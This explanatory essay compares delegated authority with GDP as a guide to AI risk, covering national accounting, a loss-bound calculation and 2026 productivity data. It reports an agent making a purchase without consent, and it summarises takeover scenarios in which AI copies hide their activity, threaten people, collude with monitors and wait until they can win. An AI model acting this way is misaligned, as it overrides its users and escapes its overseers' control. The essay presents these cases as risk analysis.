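# Whether AI systems' delegated authority can create risk before it shows up in GDP

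## What GDP measures and what delegated authority is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. For example, a furniture maker might hire a payroll firm that leaves routine work to an AI agent, which checks timesheets and sends wages. The agent costs $3,000 a year and adds almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, but it can make payments from an account holding $3 million, a thousand times its annual price.

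People who study AI risk disagree about whether GDP or delegated authority is the better guide to danger. Some look at what companies and governments have permitted AI systems to do. Others look at how little AI has so far added to output and conclude that people could still remove it at little economic cost. A government that waits for growth figures to move may act much later than one that monitors AI systems' access.

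### What GDP records

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2025) defines GDP as the total value of the goods and services a country produces, minus the value of the inputs used to produce them. Subtracting the inputs prevents double counting. Statisticians calculate each firm's value added, which is what it sells minus what it buys from other producers. BEA describes value added as the value of the labour and capital used in production. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy.

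To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the furniture maker cuts its own timber and the three firms buy only from one another.

| Firm | Annual sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, selling the agent to the payroll firm | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Payroll firm, selling its service to the furniture maker | $60,000 | $3,000 | $57,000 |
| Furniture maker, selling tables to households | $20,000,000 | $60,000 | $19,940,000 |
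| Total | $20,063,000 | $63,000 | $20,000,000 |

The three firms' sales add up to $20,063,000, but that figure counts the agent's fee three times, once in each firm's price. Their value added is $20,000,000, the same amount households spent on tables. BEA also calculates GDP by adding up final spending and by adding up incomes. The agent accounts for 0.015% of the $20 million.

If the payroll firm also gives the agent access to a second client's account, which holds $30 million, and charges nothing extra, every number in the table stays the same. GDP is a flow, a quantity measured over a quarter or a year, whereas the money in an account is a stock, a quantity measured at one moment. National accountants record stocks on balance sheets, separately from production. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the manual that statistical offices follow,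 explains the distinction. The balance sheets wouldn't show the agent's access either, because they record who has a claim on an asset, and the furniture maker owns its $3 million whoever can move it.

Even a theft would not change GDP at first. Under the same manual, a transaction between two parties requires mutual agreement, and the experts who advised on an earlier revision agreed that theft should not count as one, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Illegal activities*. A companion paper from the Division explains that when assets change hands on a large scale without consent, accountants record the change under "other flows", outside production. If the agent sent the whole $3 million to a stranger, GDP would fall only later, and only if the furniture maker could not pay its staff and made fewer tables. Statisticians designed GDP to measure production rather than power over assets,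 so this is not a defect.

### Delegated authority and its three forms

Delegated authority is the set of actions affecting others' systems, money or decisions that people have permitted an AI system to take, whether or not it takes them. A payroll agent that has never misdirected a payment has as much delegated authority as one with the same permissions that has. Delegated authority takes three main forms in the dispute over AI risk.

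The most familiar form of delegated authority is the credential, a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. A traveller hands over several credentials by asking an assistant to book a flight in a browser that is logged in to their email and has their bank card saved. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users in this way, and the airline cannot tell the agent from the customer. The paper proposes a token that names both the person who delegated and the agent that acts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly calls for outside parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and that it has permission for the specific action. Companies are building such checks into payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols developed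 by Google, by OpenAI with Stripe, and by Visa for purchases made by agents, so the payroll example is plausible.

An agent can also do its job without holding the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the credential and the agent only sends it requests. In the payroll case, the intermediary might refuse any payment above $10,000 or to anyone not on the staff list. It would also need to limit the monthly total, since 300 payments of $10,000 would still empty the account. With both limits and the staff list in place, the agent's reachable value (the money, data or services that a system could take, alter or stop with the access it holds) drops from $3 million to roughly one month's wages, payable only to employees. Its value added is still $3,000. Either measure can change a great deal without the other changing.

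Control of infrastructure is permission to change the systems that other services run on. A retailer's IT department might let an agent restart servers and edit their settings when the website slows down, and a wrong edit could take down the website, the warehouse and the tills together. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, separates agents that can only read a system's records from agents with write authority, which can make changes. An agent that learns to choose its own diagnostic queries becomes more capable but does not gain write authority. Even a crude controller has some write authority if it is permitted to carry out one approved repair.

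The remaining form, a part in decisions, is harder to see. Suppose an AI system recommends whether a bank's loan officer should approve or refuse each application, and the officer signs. On paper the system only advises. How much it decides in practice depends on how often the officer overrules it, and there is reason to think people overrule too seldom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An auditor who checked the bank's permission settings would find that the system has no authority to lend, and would miss most of what it does.

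### Capability, autonomy and dependence

Discussions of AI risk often confuse authority with three other properties. The first is capability, meaning what a system can do. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a research agent may be able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker while its owner bars it from placing one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this distinction into company procedure, with one five-level scale for what an agent could do and another for the autonomy its owner allows. The capability rating caps the autonomy rating, and managers can set autonomy well below that cap.

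The difference between what an AI agent can do and what it may do depends on how well its limits are enforced. An instruction in its prompt, such as "do not buy anything without asking", influences its behaviour, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* does not count it as an enforceable boundary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a user who told OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator made a purchase without consent, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible steps. It had the means to pay, and nothing outside the model stopped it. For judging risk, an agent's authority is therefore much better described by what its access allows than by its written instructions.

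Autonomy is how far, and for how long, a system works without a person checking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design choice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy but very little power to change anything. In another, an agent has many tools and therefore wide reach, but its autonomy is low because it asks its user before it acts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high autonomy score may show only that a system is good at tasks, not how closely anyone watches it.

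Dependence is how much an organisation would lose if an AI system were removed, which is separate from what the system is allowed to do. A hospital whose doctors dictate every note to transcription software depends on it heavily, though the software is only allowed to produce text. The furniture maker depends little on its payroll agent, because the payroll firm's clerks could go back to sending wages by hand next month, but the agent can empty the account. The dispute is about cases like the furniture maker's. Low dependence makes the agent easy to remove, but it doesn't limit the harm the agent could do before then.

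### Misalignment, leverage and the two positions

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce such a system without anyone building malice into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked exactly like learning to fetch the coin. The error was harmless in a game, but an agent with a payment key could cause real losses through the same kind of error.

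Leverage is how much damage a system could do, or how much control it could gain, if it used its abilities and access against people's wishes. It requires both abilities and access. A very capable system with no access to anything outside a chat window has little leverage, as does a weak system with powerful access it cannot use effectively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the danger of losing control of AI into three factors: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. It describes that environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system can use, and which actions it is authorised to take. An agent with access to cloud computing accounts has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both.

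The argument about GDP and authority concerns a system's ability to cause harm, not how likely it is to pursue ends that people would reject. That probability matters just as much to the overall risk, but neither growth figures nor a list of permissions can be used to estimate it. Two people could agree on it and still disagree about how much harm a system could cause. Leverage also matters without misalignment, since a thief who hijacked the payroll agent would gain control of the same $3 million.

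One view, which may be called the authority view, is that the access people have already granted AI systems gives those systems leverage, regardless of how much they add to output. Its best-known precursor is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), which argues that faster growth and the point of no return (the time after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe) are separate effects of AI progress, with separate delays. People could therefore pass the point of no return while GDP growth still looked ordinary.

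The integration view holds that low value added indicates shallow use, and that people can switch off what they barely use. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supply much of the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone gave it consequential decisions. On this view, people extend authority slowly, after a system has performed well, and revocation (withdrawing access or removing a system from use) stays easy in the meantime.

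Narayanan and Kapoor single out the adoption rate of new AI applications as the figure to track. They don't rest their case on GDP, which is a rough and late stand-in for that rate. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Someone who holds the authority view can accept that, because giving an agent a credential is a way of deploying it. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems can gain extensive access long before they do much useful work. The payroll firm example shows that they can, but we would need more evidence to know whether this can happen widely enough, and in critical enough places, to endanger more than one furniture maker.

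Judging between the two views requires specifying the harm. The payroll agent could ruin its client but could not affect the national electricity supply, so its delegated authority creates a risk of the first harm but not the second. The two indicators also need to be read separately because they have different blind spots. GDP does not measure access, and a list of permissions overstates the danger wherever a limit or quick revocation would stop the harm. Finally, one can test both indicators against actual cases by asking, for each incident in which an AI agent did damage, whether output or access would have pointed to it beforehand. The test should also include agents that had wide access and did no damage, though these are much harder to find because uneventful runs don't produce incident reports.

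## Specifying the harm and what a system would need to cause it

AI agents could do harm on different scales. The payroll agent could cost one furniture maker its $3 million. If several thousand companies ran the same agent and it failed at all of them on the same morning, wages and orders would stop across a region. If people permanently lost the ability to correct or switch off AI systems, the harm would not be mainly financial.

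The three levels of harm are organisational loss, widespread disruption and loss of control. After an organisational loss, the rest of the economy still works, and insurers, courts and other suppliers can help the victim. Widespread disruption weakens that help because those who would provide it, such as the bank and the IT contractor, may be in trouble at the same time. Loss of control is lasting because people no longer have the power to put things right.

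Even an enormous disaster need not end in loss of control. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 40% chance that people would lose control if AI systems seeking power had already done more than $1 trillion of damage. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

People who argue about GDP and delegated authority often have different levels of harm in mind. A bank's security manager who worries about an agent's payment rights is thinking of organisational loss, whereas Kokotajlo's point of no return concerns loss of control. An economist who tells the security manager that AI adds very little to output is right but hasn't addressed the manager's worry, as in the payroll agent example. Conversely, a long list of agents with payment rights shows that many companies could lose money, but several more steps are needed to show that humanity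 could lose control.

### What a system needs at each level

To do harm, a misaligned system needs the capability to cause it, access to something valuable, and enough time to act before someone stops it. Larger harms may also require copies of the same model to coordinate. A company can run thousands of copies at once, each working for a different customer.

| | Organisational loss | Widespread disruption | Loss of control |
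|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Enough to use the access it has, even by mistake | The same, if one fault appears in many places | Enough to outmanoeuvre people who have AI tools of their own |
| Access | One powerful credential | Systems at many organisations, or at one supplier they share | Money, computers and helpers that people cannot take back |
| Time | Minutes or hours | Until responders have reached every affected organisation | Long enough that shutdown no longer works |
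| Coordination | None | None, if the copies fail alike | Copies acting together, or many systems escaping control separately |

Widespread disruption can happen without any plot. In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that copies with the same weights (the numbers that fix a trained model's behaviour) are highly correlated in their alignment. If one copy misreads an unusual invoice as an instruction to pay, the others will probably do the same. He expects some correlation even between models from different companies, where the training techniques are similar. A single agent in a central position could also cause widespread disruption, for example by sending a faulty update to all of a software supplier's customers. Past software failures have followed this pattern.

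An argument that relies on copies of a model deliberately cooperating needs more support than one that relies on a shared fault. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that monitors another one and approves behaviour it can recognise as dangerous. For copies to cooperate like this, they would have to be able to coordinate and have a reason to do so. Carlsmith thinks copies of one model would probably share long-term goals, but each might instead want power only for itself.

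### A simple bound on the loss

For organisational loss and widespread disruption, a short calculation shows how access and time combine. It is an illustration and not an established risk model. Number the access grants (the separate permissions that a system holds) and let *k* stand for any one of them. Then

**loss ≤ Σₖ min(Vₖ, rₖ × tₖ)**

Here *V* is the reachable value, *r* is the fastest rate at which the system could cause losses, and *t* is the time until someone cuts its access. For each grant, the formula takes the smaller of the reachable value and the amount the system could take before its access is cut. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the grants.

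In one hypothetical deployment, a support chatbot answers customers for a large retailer and can issue refunds. In another, an agent maintains a financial firm's servers and sometimes needs, and so holds, a signing key, which is a secret code that authorises transfers from the firm's accounts.

| | Support chatbot | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per year | $50 million | $20,000 |
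| Reachable value (*V*) | Well above $0.3 million | $200 million |
| Rate of loss (*r*) | $100,000 an hour | $50 million a minute |
| Time until access ends (*t*) | 3 hours | 10 minutes |
| *r* × *t* | $0.3 million | $500 million |
| Largest possible loss | $0.3 million | $200 million |

The chatbot adds 2,500 times as much value as the maintenance agent but could lose less than a six-hundredth as much. The retailer would save $100,000 for each hour sooner it shut the chatbot down. The financial firm would gain nothing by cutting its response time from ten minutes to five, because the accounts would be empty after four. To hold the loss to $0.3 million by speed alone, it would have to cut access in about a third of a second. Capping transfers at $1 million an hour would work better, because ten minutes of misuse could then cost at most about $167,000.

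The formula does not include value added. Delegated authority affects *V* and *r*, since permission settings determine which accounts a system can reach and how much it can move. Neither indicator measures *t*, though the integration view is in effect a claim about *t*, namely that people can quickly remove a system they hardly rely on.

That claim holds for only part of the delay before access ends. Someone has to notice a problem, decide to act and carry out the decision, and low dependence shortens the decision. The retailer would lose about $5,700 of value an hour by switching off the chatbot, so a manager who thought there was only a 3% chance of runaway refunds would lose less on average by leaving it on. The maintenance agent's owner would give up about $2 an hour and could switch it off at the slightest suspicion. But a tool that is cheap to switch off isn't easier to catch misbehaving,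 and a company may well watch a $20,000 tool less closely than a $50 million one. Actual cut-off times are therefore separate evidence.

The sum matters when many organisations use the same model. If 1,000 retailers ran the chatbot and every copy failed together, the limit would be $300 million, provided each retailer stopped its copy within three hours. They might take longer, because all of them would be calling the same vendor for help. If two grants reach the same account, the formula counts the money twice, so the limit is too high but still valid.

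### What the bound leaves out

The bound describes what would happen if a system used all its access to cause losses as fast as it could. The later essay by Carlsmith separates an AI system's options from its motivations, and the bound covers only the options, not whether the system would use them. Carlsmith compares the system's best chance to "go rogue" with the best thing it could do otherwise. The comparison depends on what success would bring, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and whether the system objects to the steps along the way. An employee who could steal from the payment system weighs similar things. A company can reduce its risk by limiting a system's options or improving its motivations. Much everyday good conduct among people depends on both, since theft is difficult and most people also think it wrong.

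The bound also treats the shutdown time as fixed, although a system that hides its actions can extend it. Carlsmith's 2021 report contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. An agent that moved $50,000 a day might go unnoticed for a year and take about $18 million, far more than the chatbot could in its three hours. Estimating *t* from sudden, obvious failures will therefore underestimate the possible loss from hidden ones.

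Recovery can make the final loss much smaller than the bound, as when a bank reverses a mistaken refund or an IT team restores deleted files from a backup. Cryptocurrency transfers, however, are usually permanent. If the agent shuts down a service, the value at risk should include customers' losses during the outage, which are hard to estimate in advance.

The formula also leaves out power that nobody granted. An AI system that can only write text has no access grants, so its limit is zero, but it might persuade an employee to make a transfer. A system might also break into another computer and find new credentials there. A list of permissions therefore gives only a lower bound on what a system can reach. This hardly matters for a faulty refund chatbot, but nearly every account of loss of control depends on a system gaining power that nobody granted it.

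### The case for loss of control

Carlsmith's 2021 report sets out the case in six steps, all by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier steps are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities together.

| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
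| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5% |

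Carlsmith calls the figures unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The separate steps are more useful than the total because they show where people might disagree.

The fourth step depends on willingness. The usual argument that systems would be willing is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and staying switched on would help with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals would seek them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents would therefore pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other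 people's welfare. An AI system with some concern for people would have similar reasons to hold back.

Thorstad also tested a famous example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would act, as Operator's unapproved purchase showed. Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer, because buying something without permission is far less extreme than seeking control of the world, and he finds no known training error that comes close to producing such a goal. His objection does not reduce the risk of organisational loss, which requires only a mistake.

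The easier it would be for a system to take over the world, the weaker the motive it would need. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that his earlier work left this too vague. If a system could take over easily and by many routes, a slight preference for doing so would be enough, and few scruples would rule out every route. If the attempt were difficult and failure had serious consequences for the system, a slight preference would not be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether systems would be willing to take over is therefore about how easily they could do it.

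### Whether a system could keep power

Carlsmith's 2021 report lists what a power-seeking system might need. It would have to keep its activities secret, break into other computers, and get money and computing power. Control of automated factories, vehicles or power grids would help, as would people it could pay or threaten into working for it. He stresses that such a system would find it difficult to gain power, particularly since people would by then have better defences, including AI systems of their own.

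He also discusses how people might stop such a system. A lab that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but no single switch would stop a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He gives reasons not to rely on small failures to alert people early. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that they can't detect. More capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so visible incidents could become rarer while the danger grew. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings.

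In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive and argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running a copy took the same amount, the developer could run about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of a large company.

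Karnofsky thinks the copies could protect themselves before people unplugged their servers. They could persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or pretend to do ordinary work on a company's machines while doing something else. They could also behave well until they had a real chance of winning. This is possible, but nearly everything would have to go right for the copies. They would need to share goals, coordinate secretly and find enough human helpers. Karnofsky assumes the shared goals for the sake of argument.

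Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), doubts that intelligence brings so much power. She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She therefore does not expect a somewhat superhuman system to outdo a whole society.

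Karnofsky's numbers partly resolve this, because hundreds of millions of copies would amount to a society. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But she asks how much AI labour there would be, and how much of it would go towards seizing power instead of the work people had assigned. If AI did only a tiny share of the world's thinking for some decades, people would have time to learn how to control it. Karnofsky estimates how many copies a developer could run, not how many it would run or what they would do.

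Grace also objects that much of anyone's power comes from what society lets them do, such as own property, vote, earn money and be believed. People may not give AI systems these rights, and the proceeds of the systems' work may go to their owners. A system could get around some of these limits by theft, by impersonating a customer or through human allies, as Karnofsky suggests. Its success would depend on computer security and on how many people were willing to help it.

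Grace notes that much of the argument would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, but have not ended humanity. One answer is that corporations need human employees, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. Carlsmith's 2021 report makes a similar point, that human values guide corporations in ways they would not guide entirely non-human ones. This is a fair reply as long as AI systems can manage without people's cooperation, but for now they need people to supply electricity, chips and repairs. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

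Output figures are relevant to loss of control, though not to a single company's losses. Grace's argument depends partly on the total amount of AI labour, and value added is a rough, late indicator of it. Permissions show where a system would start, including which factories or servers it could already control. But Cold Takes also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems, and one AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more computers with money it made. Karnofsky considers this "in many ways even more dangerous" than widespread use, because the copies would face little competition for computing power. Output would look ordinary and the list of permissions would be short, so the best warning signs would be weak computer security and large amounts of computing power available to rent.

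## Reading what GDP shows about AI and what it leaves out

AI can add to GDP through investment and through use. A company that builds a data centre, a warehouse of computers that run AI models, adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody ever uses the computers. A law firm whose staff draft contracts faster with AI adds to GDP only when it sells more work, or when the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Only these gains from use indicate how far AI has entered people's work, and so how much an economy would lose by removing it. In 2026 American companies spent enormous sums on building AI, while economists struggled to find the gains from using it.

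### Growth and imported chips

US GDP, after inflation, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year; during the quarter itself, the economy grew about 1.1%. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software. The first estimate already showed investment growing at annual rates of 37.4% in computers and 9.6% in software, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

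Much of that money went abroad. Suppose a cloud company (one that rents out computers) spends $100 million on servers, of which $80 million goes to factories in Taiwan and $20 million to assemblers in Texas. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $80 million as imports, so US GDP rises by $20 million. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure included, so the imports themselves don't lower GDP.

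In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software across the whole economy with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. He found that their contributions to growth were about equal in size. Because GDP subtracts imports, the two nearly cancel. James Hamilton's assessment of the first estimate was slightly more favorable. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), he called AI investment's contribution big, but "more modest" net of imports.

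Neither calculation isolates AI. Some of the computers went to schools and accountants, and some of the imported chips went into cars. Chinn's split also leaves out data centre buildings and power stations, which American workers built in the United States, so the true net effect is probably above zero. It is still far smaller than the headlines about investment suggest, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has found a use for AI at work.

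Data centre construction will probably continue to grow. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, reports projections by four Federal Reserve staff economists who surveyed the evidence in November. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. By the end of 2027, data centre investment could exceed $880 billion a year, more than 2% of GDP, with about half spent on imports. Shortages could slow this growth, since delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five.

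Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $880 billion on data centres in 2027 and the same again in 2028, that spending would add nothing to growth in 2028, though it would still make up the same large share of GDP. A slump in data-centre construction could also drag growth down in a year when offices were using more AI than ever.

### Productivity in 2026

Gains from using AI should appear in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the standard US figure, which covers businesses outside farming. It rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was faster in the third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*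 (2026).

Quarterly productivity growth varies too much to support an argument. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, while BLS put the average for the current business cycle, which began before the pandemic, at 2.2% a year. The past year's 2.1% is therefore ordinary. BLS calculated that figure before BEA raised its estimate of output growth, so it may be revised up. If hours worked do not change, the extra output would add two or three tenths of a percentage point, leaving productivity growth slightly above the cycle's average.

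The economist Alex Imas takes a more hopeful view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Imas had written that gains on individual tasks were not yet showing up in the aggregate statistics, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Around then, BLS lowered its count of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 without changing its output figures, which raised average productivity growth for the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. AI would raise output per hour, but so would cautious hiring or better machinery, and a national total cannot separate their effects.

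### The Federal Reserve staff paper

The November paper mentioned above, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), is the fullest recent attempt to do so. It draws on surveys, official statistics, investment forecasts and other economists' studies rather than a new experiment, and focuses on generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Carollo and colleagues did most of the analysis by June 2026. They conclude that AI has so far had small effects on jobs and aggregate productivity growth, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI.

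Surveys of AI adoption disagree widely. In the Census Bureau's broad sample of American firms, about 20% say they use AI, according to a summary in 金融界. Other surveys range from 58% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the Census figure at about 18% for the end of 2025. Over nearly the same months, central banks and a university asked almost 6,000 senior executives in four countries identical questions, and 69% of businesses said they used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

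Differences in how surveys word their questions, choose firms and weight answers explain much of the gap. Weighting alone can produce a large one. Suppose 16 of 95 small firms and four of five large firms use AI. Then 20% of firms use AI, but if the five large firms together employ as many people as the 95 small ones, about 48% of employees work at a firm that uses it. Large firms do adopt AI more often than small ones, so a survey that counts firms and one that weights them by employment can both be right.

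How intensively people use AI matters more here than whether they use it. More than 40% of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it every day. Firms that have adopted it tend to use it in only a few functions, such as IT, marketing, human resources and finance. Few use it in research and development, where it might matter most for long-run growth. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than the measured gains.

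Use on this scale would barely register in GDP. Suppose, using invented hours for a rough estimate, that 40% of workers use AI for 5% of their hours and finish that work 20% sooner. The saving is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.4% of all hours. Spread over three years, it adds a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Even if the 10% who use AI daily saved a tenth of their working time, the gain would be 1%, or a third of a point a year. Changes of that size are hard to see in figures that statisticians later revise by similar amounts.

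Those sums also depend on people turning the time they save into more output. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that task-level gains do not automatically become measurable productivity. Adoption is uneven, firms need to invest in other things alongside AI, and quality can fall when people use AI for tasks it does badly.

Carollo and colleagues cite a study of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. After large language models arrived, these workers' employment fell 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. This was mostly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed many people. The affected occupations employ a limited share of the workforce, so even a sharp change within them hardly affects national employment.

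Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and they say most of the labour market transition is probably still ahead. The small effects their paper finds are for the first three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, so citing them as a forecast misuses the paper.

### AI developers' sales as a share of GDP

The same paper reports that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output measures total sales, not value added, so dividing it by GDP would not give AI's share of the economy.

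US GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so 1% is $320 billion, and every $10 billion of AI developers' annual sales equals about 0.03%. Because these sales are growing so fast, multiplying the latest quarter by four gives a better estimate of their current annual level than last year's total. If a cloud company resells a developer's model and both record the customer's payment as revenue, the payment should be counted only once. Sales to foreign customers can be included, since exports are part of GDP. For example, if developers' sales in the latest quarter hypothetically totaled $40 billion, that would be $160 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP.

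To reach 1%, developers would have to sell $320 billion a year. 金融界 reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that large cloud companies will spend about three times as much, $946 billion, on capital in 2026. Companies are investing in expected future AI sales, so the construction boom is a poor guide to current use.

However, developers' value added is less than their sales because they buy a lot from other firms, especially computing. How much they buy depends partly on who owns the machines. Here are two versions of the imaginary $160 billion, with invented costs.

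| | Developers rent their computers | Developers own their computers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $160 billion | $160 billion |
| Purchases from other firms | $110 billion | $40 billion |
| Value added | $50 billion | $120 billion |
| Sales as a share of GDP | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Value added as a share of GDP | 0.16% | 0.38% |

Statisticians subtract the rent a developer pays for servers when they calculate its value added, because rent is an input used up within the year. They don't subtract the price of servers the developer owns, because those are investments that last for years. Between the columns, the developers' share of GDP more than doubles and the cloud companies' share shrinks to match, even though the developers have the same models, customers and access to those customers' systems.

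A developer's sale to another business does not add to GDP by itself, because the fee is subtracted from the buyer's value added. GDP rises only if the buyer sells more, or frees people and supplies that are then used to produce something elsewhere. A household's chatbot subscription counts directly, because the household is the final buyer. Developers' revenue can therefore grow quickly for some time while businesses gain very little from what they bought.

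Revenue can also understate an agent's value. An agent that costs $1,000 might save its owner $50,000, and competition between developers might keep the price that low for years.

### Output that GDP records late or not at all

Some uses of AI never produce a sale. Statisticians count software that a company writes for its own use, but they value it at roughly what it cost to make. A bank whose engineers spend $2 million building a tool adds $2 million to recorded investment, whether the tool is useless or saves the bank $20 million a year. If AI lets the engineers build the same tool for $200,000, recorded investment could drop by 90%, unless the statisticians' price index catches the fall in cost. The tool's savings show up later in the bank's sales and expenses, where nobody can tell them apart from the effects of good management. AI companies that use their best models for their own research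 are an extreme case.

When people use AI for free, GDP includes at most the advertising that supports the service. About half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, mostly to look things up and to write, according to a survey in 金融界.

Governments rarely sell their services, so US statisticians value them at cost. A tax office might spend $50 million a year to process a million returns. If it spends another $2 million on AI and processes two million returns, its recorded output in current prices rises by only 4%. If it instead uses AI to process the original million returns with $10 million less in wages, its recorded output falls. Some countries avoid part of this problem by counting things such as medical treatments directly. The BLS productivity figure excludes general government, so an agency could give AI systems a large part in decisions about taxes or benefits without changing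 that figure.

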